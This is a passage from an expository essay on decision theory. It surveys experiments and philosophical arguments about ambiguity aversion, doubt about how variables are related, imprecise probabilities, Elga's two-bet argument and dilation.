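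The earlier rounds used larger prizes, about $100 in 2013 and $50 in 2014, but kept the difference at one dollar. Among 111 people who answered consistently and treated the two colours alike, 41 strictly avoided bets on the relation and 10 strictly favoured them. Together these violations made up 46% of the group, well above the 27% found with pairwise choices in 2015. Part of the gap may be because a dollar was a smaller fraction of the prize in the earlier rounds, so weaker preferences would have shown up. These subjects also had to pick one colour in advance, so they could not hedge by betting on red in one question and black in another. Hedging is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

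### Two urns with one unknown composition

If both urns have the same unknown share p of red balls, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2. A model that assumes this can't describe someone who prefers a fair coin to an unknown urn but also prefers that urn to "same". In the 2015 round, 12 of the 60 people who strictly avoided the unknown urn in the pairwise Ellsberg questions also strictly avoided bets on the relation. With choice lists, 9 of 30 did. The model can't fit these 21 people, however many priors over p we allow.

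The model does fit people who avoid the unknown urn but favour bets on the relation. Suppose a worst-case agent thinks that the share of red is either 0.3 in both urns or 0.7 in both. A bet on red has a worst-case chance of 0.3, and so does a bet on black. The chance of a match is 0.58 either way, and the chance of different colours is 0.42. This agent prefers the fair coin to red, but also prefers "same" to red and "different" to black. In the pairwise choices, 8 of the 60 people had this pattern. In the choice lists, 13 of the 30 did, which is more than the number who contradicted the model. The experiment shows that some people doubt whether the urns are alike, but it doesn't show that this is the usual attitude.

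### People who get the relation wrong

A better-known group of experiments concerns correlation neglect, the tendency to treat related variables as independent. In a 2019 study, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked people to estimate a number from several reports that shared a source. Suppose four sources give estimates of 40, 20, 20 and 20, whose average is 25. A person sees the first estimate directly, but sees each of the others only after someone has averaged it with the first. The reports are then 40, 30, 30 and 30. A careful person can work backwards to the original estimates and answer 25. Someone who treats the reports as independent averages them and answers 32.5, counting the first source several times. Many of the subjects made this kind of mistake, though others handled the reports correctly.

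Erik Eyster and Georg Weizsäcker found something similar in investment choices. They gave people pairs of problems in which the available portfolios offered the same possible returns, but the underlying assets were correlated in one problem and not in the other. Anyone who cared only about the returns should have chosen the same portfolio in both, but subjects often didn't. They tended to treat correlated assets as if they were independent, or to split their money evenly between the two.

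Subjects in both experiments knew the true joint distribution or could work it out. Epstein and Halevy point out that neither experiment was designed to test for violations of probabilistic sophistication. A person who wrongly assumes independence, like the trader who overpaid for the senior claim on two loans, still has a joint distribution in mind and so isn't in doubt about how the variables are related.

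Correlation neglect can't explain the choices in the two-urn experiment either. Someone who assumes that the urns are independent, and that red and black are equally likely, gives all four bets a chance of 1/2, so they will always choose the bet that pays an extra dollar. If correlation neglect was common among the subjects, it would have made violations rarer.

Christine Laudenbach, Michael Ungeheuer and Martin Weber reported in 2023 that how people learn about a relation affects whether they use it. Investors who read a description of the joint probabilities of two assets' returns largely ignored the correlation. Those who saw a series of returns drawn from the same joint distribution took it into account when deciding how much to diversify. So people can respond sensibly to a relation when they have seen examples of it, but we can't infer from this what they do when they have no examples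 and know they have none, as in the two-urn experiment.

### Do people just dislike complicated bets?

A bet on whether two balls match takes more effort to understand than a bet on the colour of one. People might avoid it for that reason, even if they have no particular doubts about how the urns are related. Epstein and Halevy ran two control treatments in 2014 to test this explanation.

In the first, subjects knew that each urn held one red and one black ball, so every bet had exactly a 1/2 chance of winning. Still, 20 of 43 people (47%) gave up the extra dollar in at least one choice between a single-urn bet and a bet on both urns, compared with 50 of 78 (64%) when the contents were unknown. The difference is statistically significant, so unknown contents had some effect. But the control suggests that many of the strict preferences in the main experiment had nothing to do with unknown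 contents.

The second control used only one unknown urn, containing two balls, so there could be no doubt about how two urns were related. Subjects could bet on the colour of one ball or on whether two draws would match, with the first ball put back before the second draw. In this control, 8 of 37 people (22%) strictly preferred a bet on their chosen colour to a bet on "same", compared with 34 of 75 (45%) when the draws came from two urns.

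Epstein and Halevy take this as evidence that people are unsure how the variables are related, but the comparison probably overstates how unsure they are. With one urn, "same" is never the worse bet, as a list of the urn's possible contents shows.

| Contents of the urn | Chance that red wins | Chance that "same" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Two red balls | 100% | 100% |
| One of each | 50% | 50% |
| Two black balls | 0% | 100% |

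With two urns, "same" has no such advantage. Some people who dislike complicated bets may therefore have avoided "same" in the main experiment but chosen it in the control because it was clearly better there. The control also gives a rough measure of confusion, since the eight people who preferred the single colour gave up a dollar of prize money for a bet that could never have a better chance of winning.

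An earlier paper, *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007), suggests that complexity matters in Ellsberg's own problem. Halevy offered people bets on four urns, each holding ten balls coloured red or black. The first held five of each colour, and the contents of the second were unknown. For the third, a randomly drawn ticket numbered from 0 to 10 would determine the number of red balls. The fourth was equally likely to be all red or all black. A bet on either colour from the first, third or fourth urn wins with probability 1/2, but the third and fourth urns are compound lotteries, in which one random draw determines the odds of the next. People who combine the probabilities correctly should value these three bets equally.

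Subjects stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer then generated a random offer, and they sold the bet if the offer was above their price. Of the 114 people who valued the unknown urn differently from the first urn, 113 also did not value the three known urns equally. Of the 28 who valued those two urns equally, 22 valued all three known urns equally.

This association is very close, but the method may exaggerate it. Both tests use the price of the first urn and require exact equality, so one careless answer about that urn could make a person fail both. A 2015 study by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues, cited by Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, found a much weaker association.

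Halevy also found that people disliked compound lotteries in different ways. Some valued the first and fourth urns equally and the third less. Others liked the first urn best, then the third, then the fourth. These two patterns were about equally common and match different theories of how people handle a draw made in stages.

People can easily think of a bet on "same" as a compound lottery, in which chance first determines how the urns are related and then which balls come out. They may give every possible relation a probability, as the agent in Epstein and Halevy's model does, and still avoid the bet because they don't combine the two stages. If so, the 35 violations would still be violations, but they would come from how people combine probabilities, not from the lack of a probability for the relation.

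### Bets that can only be better

In some recent experiments, people have avoided ambiguity even when it could only improve their chances. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, used one urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and another with unknown proportions. In the main bets, subjects won $3 if two draws from the same urn matched, with the first ball put back before the second draw. By the inequality above, the chance of a match from the unknown urn is at least 50%. If it held 60 red and 40 blue balls, the chance would be 52%.

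The sample was 708 American adults who passed checks for attention and consistency. They valued each bet using a list of sure amounts from $0 to $3.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of one ball, known urn | 50% | $1.18 |
| Two balls match, known urn | 50% | $1.10 |
| Two balls match, unknown urn | At least 50% | $1.01 |

In the main result, 55% of people valued the first bet above the third, although the third can't have a lower chance of winning. This comparison combines two changes, because the third bet has an extra draw as well as unknown contents. When both bets involved two draws, 45% valued the known urn more highly. The average value fell by about 9 cents when a second draw made the bet more complicated, and by about 9 cents more when the contents became unknown.

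These percentages come from separate valuations of the bets, not from direct choices between them, so someone who was indifferent but gave slightly different valuations could fall into either group. But random errors would tend to cancel out in the averages, and the differences between the averages are statistically significant.

Jabarian and Lazarus also checked whether people understood that an uneven urn makes a match more likely. On average, 179 subjects valued a bet on a match at $0.99 when told that an urn of 100 balls held between 40 and 60 red ones, $1.32 when told between 60 and 100, and $2.08 when told between 95 and 100. Of these subjects, 147 put the three bets in the correct order. About half of the 179 answered these questions before the main bets, but the 179 as a whole avoided the wholly unknown urn about as much as the other subjects did. The correct orderings are good evidence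 that most people understood what happens when an urn is known to be mostly red, but weaker evidence that they saw why an urn that might be mostly red or mostly blue is also a good bet.

Subjects might also have made a different mistake, one closer to doubt about how variables are related. They might have treated two draws from one unknown urn as if they came from separate urns. Jabarian and Lazarus therefore offered 192 people a similar bet on two unknown urns with independently determined contents. These people valued it at only about 2 cents less than the bet on one urn, a difference that could be due to chance, so the experiment can't rule out this mistake. Jabarian and Lazarus reply that the chance of a match would still be at least 50%. That is true if the same random procedure fills both urns. But someone who doubted this might fear that red was more likely on the first draw and blue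 on the second, which could put the chance of a match below 50%.

People who valued the simple known bet more highly relative to the unknown two-ball bet also tended to dislike compound lotteries more, with a correlation of about 0.95 after adjusting for measurement error. This supports Halevy's finding, although the method again inflates the correlation. Both measures start from the value of the same simple bet, so anyone who especially likes that bet will score highly on both. The correlation would be 0.5 even if people's values for the three bets were unrelated and equally varied. Still, 0.95 is high enough to make it hard to separate a dislike of unknown odds from a dislike of complicated ones.

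Chun-Lei Yang and Lan Yao used a different payment in 2017. Their subjects chose between two urns of red and white balls, one half red and the other with an unknown mix, and drew two balls from the chosen urn with replacement. They received one prize if the first ball was white and another of the same size if the second was red. The average is one prize whatever the mix, but the half-red urn gives a 25% chance of no prize and a 25% chance of two. If 80% of the balls are white, each chance is only 16%. The known urn therefore offers the more dispersed lottery, and a spread-averse subject should choose the unknown one. According to Kuzmics and colleagues, between 27% and 52% of subjects, depending on the treatment, made choices that neither expected utility nor the standard models of ambiguity aversion can explain.

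Kuzmics and colleagues ran an experiment closer to Ellsberg's. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls. The other held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow, and won $10 if the ball drawn was that colour. They would see two draws from the unknown urn before betting, but had to say in advance which colour they would bet on after each possible result.

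Most people planned to bet on white if the two draws had different colours, which wins 49% of the time. They could have done better by planning to bet on green after drawing green then yellow, and on yellow after drawing yellow then green. These two sequences are equally likely whatever the urn holds, so this plan always wins 50% of the time on average. For example, if 70% of the balls are green, the first bet wins with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. The standard models of ambiguity aversion, including the worst-case rule, predict that people will not choose the worse plan. Yet 18 of 27 subjects chose a plan that was worse than some other plan whatever the urn held.

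With so few subjects, the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 83%. The task is also harder than Ellsberg's. Kuzmics and colleagues respond that 15 of the 17 people who bet on white after both mixed results said they would have made the same bet without seeing any draws. They think the same motive explains both choices, so the standard models may not be the right explanation of Ellsberg's results either.

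Alternatively, people may have answered the four questions one at a time. A worst-case agent who considers a single bet after a mixed result has good reason to choose white. The agent would see the advantage of the mixed plan only by considering the questions together, as with the schedule of orders in the previous section. If people don't do this, the standard models may describe how they evaluate each bet but not how they make plans. Epstein and Halevy's results are also easier to interpret if subjects treated each question separately.

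### Separating complexity from doubt

Several studies conclude that complexity and ambiguity both affect people's choices. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) built a model in which people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn because it is complex, and tested it with lotteries ranging from a simple known bet to one like the unknown urn. They found that aversion to complexity played an important role, separate from the role of beliefs. Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023), in *More Ambiguous or More Complex?*, combined earlier data with a new experiment and also found that both complexity and ambiguity can drive preferences.

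Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that subjects did not fully understand their task. When the researchers explained it further, choices moved towards what models of ambiguity aversion predict, whether or not those choices also fitted expected utility. If avoiding ambiguity were only a mistake, the explanations should have made people do it less. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people find such behaviour reasonable once they understand the options.

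More recent evidence suggests that the bets may not reflect beliefs at all. In experiments reported in *What I Disbelieve* (2026), people rated how firmly they disbelieved statements such as "the ball will be red" or "the ball will be black or yellow". These ratings showed very little of Ellsberg's pattern. But when the same people placed bets, they avoided the unknown colours about as often as people in other studies did, and their ratings were not significantly related to their bets. One possible reason is that degrees of disbelief are too coarse. A person who knows that red has a chance of 1/3, and that black could have any chance up to 2/3, may have no reason to disbelieve either. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every refusal to bet as a sign that the person lacks a belief.

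A cleaner test of doubt about how variables are related would tell subjects the odds of each variable and keep the bets equally complicated. Suppose a box holds 100 cards, each red or black on the front and red or black on the back. Subjects know that 50 cards have a red front and 50 have a red back. One group also knows that there are 25 cards of each of the four color combinations. The other group doesn't know how the fronts and backs are paired.

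For both groups, a bet on a red front wins with probability 1/2. A bet that the two sides match also wins with probability 1/2 for the first group, but for the second group the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose more people in the second group than in the first preferred betting on the front, whichever colour won, to betting on either a match or a mismatch. The extra effort of checking two sides couldn't explain the difference, because both groups face the same bets. Nor could the unknown contents of a single urn, because everyone knows the odds for each side. A critic could still say that missing numbers make a bet more complicated, but that kind of complexity would be hard to distinguish from doubt about how the sides are related.

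## Is an agent without a single probability still coherent?

People who avoid bets on how variables are related may be making a mistake or reacting sensibly to what they don't know. Economists and philosophers often say a rational agent must be coherent, but they use the word for at least four different requirements. The table shows which of these requirements Ellis's worst-case agent meets, first for the two temperature bets and then for the linked coins.

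| Requirement | What the agent must do | Temperature bets | Linked coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent ranking | Rank every pair of options, without cycles | Met | Met |
| Conceivable dominance | Never prefer an option that pays less in every combination they think possible | Met | Met |
| Safe prices | Never buy for more than they would sell for, or accept trades that together lose money in every combination they think possible | Met | Met |
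| Actual dominance | Never prefer an option that pays less in every combination that can really occur | Not met | Met |

The worst-case rule gives every portfolio a number, so the agent's ranking is consistent. The agent also respects conceivable dominance. If one portfolio pays more than another in every combination the agent thinks possible, its expected utility is higher under every prior, so its lowest expected utility is higher too.

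Being able to rank every option is separate from having probabilities. Ellis's agent can rank all portfolios but has no single joint distribution. Neth describes the opposite case, in which someone finds two investment portfolios too complicated to compare but may still have a precise probability for every event. Some philosophers deny that a rational agent must rank everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Mark Kaplan distinguishes being undecided between two options from finding them equally good. An extra dollar on one option should settle the choice if you find them equally good, but may not if you are undecided.

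The requirement of safe prices comes from the statistician Peter Walley, who let an agent have one price for buying an asset and a higher one for selling it. For example, the earlier agent with square-root utility thinks that r, the probability that both temperature bets pay, is at most 1/4. If they start with only cash, they will buy the pair for up to about $85 and sell it short for about $115 or more.

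A risk-averse agent whose wealth is certain accepts a trade only if its average profit is at least zero under every prior. The average profit of several such trades together is then also at least zero, so they can't add up to a loss in every combination of values that the agent thinks possible.

### Selling a certain $100 for $94

The same agent can still lose money for certain if they already own the pair, for example because a friend gave it to them. In the worst case the pair is worth 13.90 to them, the same as about $93 in cash, so they will sell it for $94. But the pair always pays exactly $100, so selling it leaves them $6 worse off than keeping it, whatever the temperature turns out to be.

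The agent thinks the sale could gain them $94 if neither bet pays, or cost them $6 if one pays or $106 if both pay. Only the $6 loss can really happen. A trader can't repeat the trade by selling the pair back for $94, because the agent's ranking has no cycles and they would buy it back only for less.

An agent who is certain that r is 1/4 has a single joint distribution and maximises expected utility, but will also sell for $94, because 1/4 is the value that the worst-case agent uses to judge the pair. Both agents lose $6 because they don't know that 30°C is 86°F, so the loss doesn't come from having several priors.

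The agent with a single estimate is easier to exploit in another way. Suppose they can choose between b with an extra $7 and b_C with a short position in b_F. The second option always pays $7 less, but the agent values it at 8.54 and the first at 8.52, so they choose it and give up a guaranteed $7. The worst-case agent values the short position at 7.07 and takes the better option.

The worst-case agent's priors include the true relation, so the agent dislikes complexity in the sense described earlier and is therefore safe here. They can suffer a certain loss only when they give up a portfolio, as they did with the gift. Ellis notes that an agent with one joint distribution has this protection only if they see every relation correctly.

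### Consequences that the agent hasn't worked out

The definitions of the two scales make 30°C equal to 86°F, but someone may know the conversion rule (multiply by 1.8 and add 32) without thinking to apply it to the two bets. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if they know every logical and mathematical consequence of what they know. Such an agent would see that the pair is worth $100.

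Savage's theory assumes logical omniscience, because it treats two acts with the same outcome in every state as a single act. Savage conceded in 1967 that this was a difficulty. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must first calculate it to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. In 1999, the economist Barton Lipman showed how to describe people who are not logically omniscient in the usual language of states, probabilities and utilities. Such people may give weight to impossible states, such as the one among Ellis and Piccione's enlarged states in which both temperature bets pay.

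However, doubt about a relation often isn't doubt about logic. An investor can't calculate whether two companies will fail together, and the agent with the linked coins can't calculate how the hidden mechanism works. All four combinations of heads and tails are logically possible, so conceivable dominance and actual dominance require the same thing, and the agent meets both. The linked coins are therefore a better case for asking whether rationality requires probabilities, because more computing power wouldn't resolve the agent's doubt.

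### Must an agent name a single price?

De Finetti's argument for probabilities assumes that a person has one price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket. But the risk-neutral agent who thinks the linked coins' chance of matching is between 0.2 and 0.8 buys a ticket that pays $100 on a match only at $20 or less, and sells one only at $80 or more. Their prices for a $100 ticket on a mismatch are the same. An opponent who sells them both tickets collects at most $40 and pays out $100, while an opponent who buys both pays at least $160 and gets back $100. Neither opponent can profit, so de Finetti's argument gives this agent no reason to change their prices.

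We could force the agent to name a single price by requiring them to either buy or sell at any price of p dollars. Their worst expected profit is then 20 − p from buying and p − 80 from selling. Buying is better below $50 and selling above it, so the agent names $50 for a match. They also name $50 for a mismatch, and the two prices add up to $100, as de Finetti requires. But they would name $50 for a ticket on the first coin too, whose chance they know exactly, so a forced price of $50 doesn't show whether the agent knows the chance.

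Forcing an agent to set a single price can even cause a sure loss. Suppose exactly one of three companies will win a contract. An agent thinks one company has a 60% chance and the others 20% each, but has no idea which is the favourite. For a ticket that pays $100 if a given company wins, the agent's worst expected profit in dollars is 20 − p from buying at price p and p − 60 from selling. These are equal at $40, so an agent who must either buy or sell will buy at any price below $40. If each ticket costs $39 and the agent considers them one at a time, they will buy all three, paying $117 for a certain $100. If they were free to refuse, they would pay no more than $20 for each.

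This particular problem doesn't arise with two yes-or-no variables whose separate chances are known, because r is then the only unknown and all the forced prices correspond to the middle value of its range.

The philosopher Jon Williamson defends single prices by arguing that refusing a bet reveals little about belief, since someone might turn down every bet except at extremely favourable odds, whatever they think the chances are. Kaplan objects that a person who names 0.8 because they have to name something may have no reason for choosing that number. Williamson's point is a good reason not to infer beliefs from one refusal. But the agent with the linked coins has a single price of $50 for a ticket on the first coin, so a general reluctance to bet can't explain why their prices for a match are so far apart.

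### Consistent beliefs and justified beliefs

Even if "Bayesian rationality" consists in using probabilities properly, as Machina and Schmeidler hold, it doesn't follow that a rational person must be a Bayesian. The 1992 theorem can't establish this either, since it assumes P4*, the axiom that the agent with the linked coins violates.

In a 2009 paper, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued that rational people may lack probabilities. They held that rationality involves a compromise between consistency and justification. A person with no information can satisfy Savage's axioms only by choosing probabilities arbitrarily, and it may be more rational to admit having none. They also found the axioms more convincing when the states come naturally from the problem than when a theorist constructs them, which is a reason to be careful about applying the axioms to Ellis and Piccione's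 enlarged states.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example of evidence that doesn't seem to support any particular number. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be strange to insist that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is 54% rather than 18% or 91%. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who thinks the right response to such evidence is a range of probabilities. Joyce doesn't think that having no reason to consider one possibility more likely than another is a reason to give them equal probabilities.

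*Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler 2014) explains the problem with representing ignorance by spreading probability evenly. A person who knows nothing about a quantity also knows nothing about its reciprocal, but an even spread over the quantity is uneven over its reciprocal.

We can see this with the linked coins. If the agent spreads their belief evenly over match chances from 0.2 to 0.8, the average chance of a match is 0.5. But they could instead spread it evenly over the average number of times they would have to toss the pair to get a match. This number is one divided by the chance of a match, so it lies between 1.25 and 5. With this even spread, the average chance of a match is only about 0.37.

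With coins, the agent has some reason to give a match a probability of 0.5, because relabelling the sides of one coin turns every match into a mismatch. There is no such symmetry between two companies failing together and only one of them failing, so a single probability is harder for the investor to justify.

A critic can ask for the same justification of a range, such as why it should run from 0.2 to 0.8 and not from 0.19 to 0.81. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. There is a better answer when the agent knows each variable's chances and nothing else, because those chances then determine the range. For two fair coins, r can be anything from 0 to 1/2. But a worst-case agent with this range would pay nothing for a ticket on a match and would sell one only for $100. A narrower range leads to less extreme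 behaviour, but the agent then needs a reason for its limits.

### Elga's two bets

Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent can't have ranges of probabilities, although he finds them natural. His argument uses two bets on a statement H, such as "the linked coins will match."

| | Coins match | Coins don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |
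| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

Elga offers bet A, then offers bet B as soon as the agent has accepted or refused bet A. The agent knows the whole arrangement in advance, cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and doesn't change their mind about H between the offers.

An agent with a single probability for a match accepts A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they always accept at least one bet. An agent with a range from 20% to 80% might consider each bet optional and refuse both. They would then get nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed them $5. Elga thinks this is clearly irrational, but admits he has no further argument for this premise and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly.

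The agent with the linked coins has this problem only because H is about how the coins are related. If H were instead the claim that the first coin will land heads, the agent would know that H has a probability of 1/2. Each bet would then have an expected profit of $2.50, and the agent would accept both.

### Looking ahead to the second bet

With a range from 20% to 80%, each bet has a worst expected profit of −$5. A worst-case agent who considers each bet on its own will therefore refuse both. But Elga's agent knows that the second bet is coming. Chandler shows that a worst-case agent who takes this into account won't refuse both. For the linked coins, the reasoning is as follows:

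1. If the agent has accepted A, then also accepting B gives a certain $5. Keeping A alone has a worst expected profit of −$5, so they will accept B.
2. If the agent has refused A, then B alone has a worst expected profit of −$5, so they will refuse it.
3. Accepting A therefore leads to $5, and refusing it leads to nothing. The agent accepts A and then B.

Chandler proves that this works for any range of probabilities. If the lowest probability of a match is above 40%, B is attractive by itself, so an agent who had refused A would still accept B. If the lowest probability is 40% or less, the worst case after refusing A is at most $0, while the worst case after accepting A is at least $5. The proof assumes that the agent expects to remember the first choice, keep the same beliefs and choose rationally at the second step.

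Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that his argument does not rule out the worst-case rule. He credited Teddy Seidenfeld, who had raised related points in correspondence, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, who had reached the same conclusion independently.

This defence fails if the agent isn't confident that the second bet will come. Suppose they think it will come with probability q. If they accept A, they get $5 if B follows, and otherwise hold A alone. In the worst case, accepting A is worth

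5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5.

They therefore refuse A if q is below 1/2. If Elga then offers B after all, they refuse that too. An agent with a single probability never refuses both bets, whatever q is. This case doesn't violate Elga's premise, which applies only when the agent knows that both offers will come, but it shows how much the worst-case agent's choices depend on knowing which bets will be offered.

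### Plans and changes of mind

Elga considers several other ways for an agent with a range to avoid refusing both bets, including pricing every bet at the midpoint of the range. In the toothpaste example, a range from 10% to 80% would make a $100 ticket worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence doesn't support a probability of exactly 45%, it doesn't support a price of exactly $45 either. He later credited the philosopher Sarah Moss with a further objection, that midpoint prices may not match any single probability measure. The forced prices for the three companies are an example.

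Another proposal is that an agent's range of probabilities narrows when they act. After refusing A, they would keep only the probabilities that justified the refusal, those of 60% or more, and would then accept B. Elga replies that choices aren't evidence. Wearing a rain poncho shouldn't make you more confident that it will rain. Similarly, refusing a bet on the coins gives the agent no information about how the coins are linked.

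An agent could also plan to accept B whenever they refuse A, or judge the whole sequence of choices instead of each choice separately. Elga argues against both ideas by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. She might be offered B after refusing A, or without ever having been offered A. Her beliefs and the amounts she can win or lose are the same in both situations. Elga concludes that if she may refuse B in one, she may refuse it in the other. Some philosophers disagree, because people who keep to their plans often do better.

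The worst-case agent doesn't need to settle this dispute. Once they have accepted A, they want B because it removes the risk from A. They also treat Sally's two situations alike, refusing B in both.

Planning matters more for an agent who follows Bewley's rule and leaves their current position only when every prior favours the change. They refuse A and then B. If they compared whole sequences at the start, they would see that accepting both bets is better than refusing both under every prior. Having accepted A, they could keep to a plan of accepting both without acting against any preference, because they can't rank holding both bets against holding A alone. Elga objects that someone who doesn't mind breaking plans has no reason to accept B just because they planned to.

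### Accepting that an agent may refuse both

The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Under his rule, an option is permissible if it is best according to at least one of the agent's probability measures, and the agent can use a different measure for each choice. The agent could refuse A because a match might be very likely, then refuse B because it might be very unlikely. Chandler proves that this rule can permit refusing both even when the agent looks ahead.

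Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also defend rules that merely permit the agent to refuse both. They argue that if Elga's reasoning were sound, it would show that no two goods can be incomparable, which they find too strong. Their reply answers the charge of irrationality only by allowing the agent to give up $5 for nothing, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who shares Elga's reaction to the bets.

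Moss compares the agent to someone facing a moral dilemma. On her account, an agent with several probability measures can act on one of them and later change their mind, so refusing both bets needn't be irrational. This helps explain why people change their choices. It is less helpful with the linked coins, where an agent may prefer the first coin to both "same" and "different" without ever changing their mind.

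Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) treats disagreement among priors as a kind of vagueness. On this view, a claim about what an agent should do is definitely true only if it is true according to all their priors. Whatever the chance of a match, at least one of Elga's bets is worth taking. Refusing both is therefore wrong according to all the agent's priors, although which bet to take depends on the prior.

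The same reasoning rules out the choices that show doubt about the relation. Suppose the bets on "same" and "different" each pay $101, while the bet on the first coin pays $100. For every value of r, at least one of the first two bets is better than the bet on the first coin, so choosing the first coin both times involves a mistake under every prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley has argued that a version of Ellsberg's choices is a problem for Moss's theory, Rinard's and Rohan Sud's.

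The table compares the main rules for the agent who thinks the chance of a match is between 20% and 80%. The last column covers a single choice between a bet on the first coin and a bet on either "same" or "different", with the extra dollar on the bet about the relation.

| Rule | Refuses both of Elga's bets? | Prefers the first coin in either choice? |
|---|---|---|
| One probability for a match | No | Not in both |
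| Midpoint of the range | No | No |
| Worst case, each bet considered alone | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case, looking ahead | No | Yes |
| Levi: best under some prior | Permitted | Permitted |
| Rinard: all priors must agree | No | Not definitely permitted in both |

Only the worst-case agent who looks ahead is sure to avoid Elga's loss and still prefers the first coin in either choice. But if this agent knew in advance that they would face both coin choices and that both would count, they would choose "same" and then "different", which guarantees $101. So looking ahead protects them from the loss but also hides their doubt, as a schedule of buying and selling orders does.

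Bradley and Steele point out that the worst-case rule has counterintuitive consequences in other problems. For example, Elga mentions Seidenfeld's finding that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

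## What happens when such an agent receives information?

You can learn about one variable by observing another if you know how the two are related, but if you don't, the observation may leave you less sure than before. An agent who judges each option by its worst case will therefore sometimes pay to avoid the observation.

Suppose the agent with the linked coins thinks that r, the probability of two heads, could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Before the toss, they know that the second coin has an even chance of landing heads. If they then see the first coin land heads, the chance that the second also landed heads is, by Bayes' rule, r divided by 1/2, or 2r. If they see the first coin land tails, the chance of heads on the second is 1 − 2r. Both 2r and 1 − 2r could be anything from 0 to 1, so after seeing either result, the agent has no idea of the chance of heads on the second coin, which they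 knew exactly before the toss.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, call it dilation when the agent's range of probabilities for an event after receiving information strictly contains the earlier range, whatever the agent observes.

Dilation can occur even when the agent knows something about r. If one event has probability a and another has probability b, the chance of the second is r/a when the first occurs and (b − r)/(1 − a) when it doesn't. Both equal b if the events are independent (r = ab). An agent who considers values of r both above and below ab will therefore have a range that extends above and below b, whether or not the first event occurs. For the coins, a range for r from 0.1 to 0.4 gives the second coin a chance of heads between 0.2 and 0.8 after either result. But if r is between 0.3 and 0.45, heads on the first coin raises that chance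 to between 0.6 and 0.9, and tails lowers it to between 0.1 and 0.4, so the agent learns something useful without knowing exactly how much.

Watching one coin can't reduce the doubt about r, because that coin lands heads half the time whatever r is. The maximum-likelihood rule, under which the agent keeps only the priors that gave the observation its highest probability, doesn't help either. Every prior gave the observation a probability of 1/2, so the agent keeps them all. Watching both coins over many tosses would help. But *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some models dilation still occurs as the amount of data grows without limit.

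### Paying not to look

Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if the second coin lands heads. The agent is risk neutral, judges each choice by its worst case, and thinks r is between 0.1 and 0.4.

| What the agent has seen | Chance of heads on the second coin | Worst expected profit from buying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | $10 |
| First coin heads | 0.2 to 0.8 | −$20 |
| First coin tails | 0.2 to 0.8 | −$20 |

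The agent plans to buy the ticket, but changes their mind after seeing the first coin, however it lands. If they foresee this and can't buy until after the first toss, they will pay up to $10 for someone to cover the coin. Unlike Savage's businessman, this agent buys without knowing the result even though they would refuse if they knew either result.

The change of mind can also guarantee that they lose money. If they buy the ticket for $40 and then see the first coin, the ticket is worth only $20 to them in the worst case. They will sell it for $21 and lose $19, and the person who trades with them needn't know anything about the coins. An agent whose prices rule out a sure loss at any one time can therefore still suffer one when their information changes.

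This happens because the worst value of r is 0.1 after heads and 0.4 after tails. Before the toss, a plan to buy whatever happens protects the agent against both, since a low r hurts after heads exactly as much as it helps after tails. Once the agent has seen the coin, buying after the other result can no longer offset the harm from a bad r.

An expected-utility maximiser with one value of r is never in this position. If r is 0.4, for example, they buy after heads, because the second coin then has an 80% chance of landing heads, and refuse after tails. Their expected profit is $20, compared with $10 if they don't look, so they would pay up to $10 to see the first coin. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with Ramsey's and the statistician I. J. Good's result that free information is worth having before a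 decision.

### White's painted coin

In 2010, the philosopher Roger White used a case of dilation to argue against using ranges of probabilities. In his example, you have no idea whether a statement p is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. The coin lands with "p" facing up, so it has landed heads if p is true and tails if it isn't.

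Before the toss, you gave heads a probability of 1/2 and p a range from 0 to 1. Now heads and p must have the same probability or range. White finds it absurd that seeing "p" should make you unsure whether a fair coin landed heads. He also thinks the toss can't have given you any evidence about p, so he concludes that p should have had a probability of 1/2 all along.

The painted coin works the same way as the linked coins. "The coin lands heads" and "the side marked p lands up" each have a known chance of 1/2. If p has probability x, both happen with probability x/2, which could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The toss is independent of whether p is true, but you don't know how landing heads is related to which statement faces up.

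James Joyce, who defends ranges, replied that once you have seen "p", you have evidence about how the coin landed besides its fairness. You know that it landed heads only if p is true, and your evidence about p is very poor. Seeing "p" is evidence for heads if p is likely and for tails if p is unlikely, and the wide range expresses your doubt about which it is.

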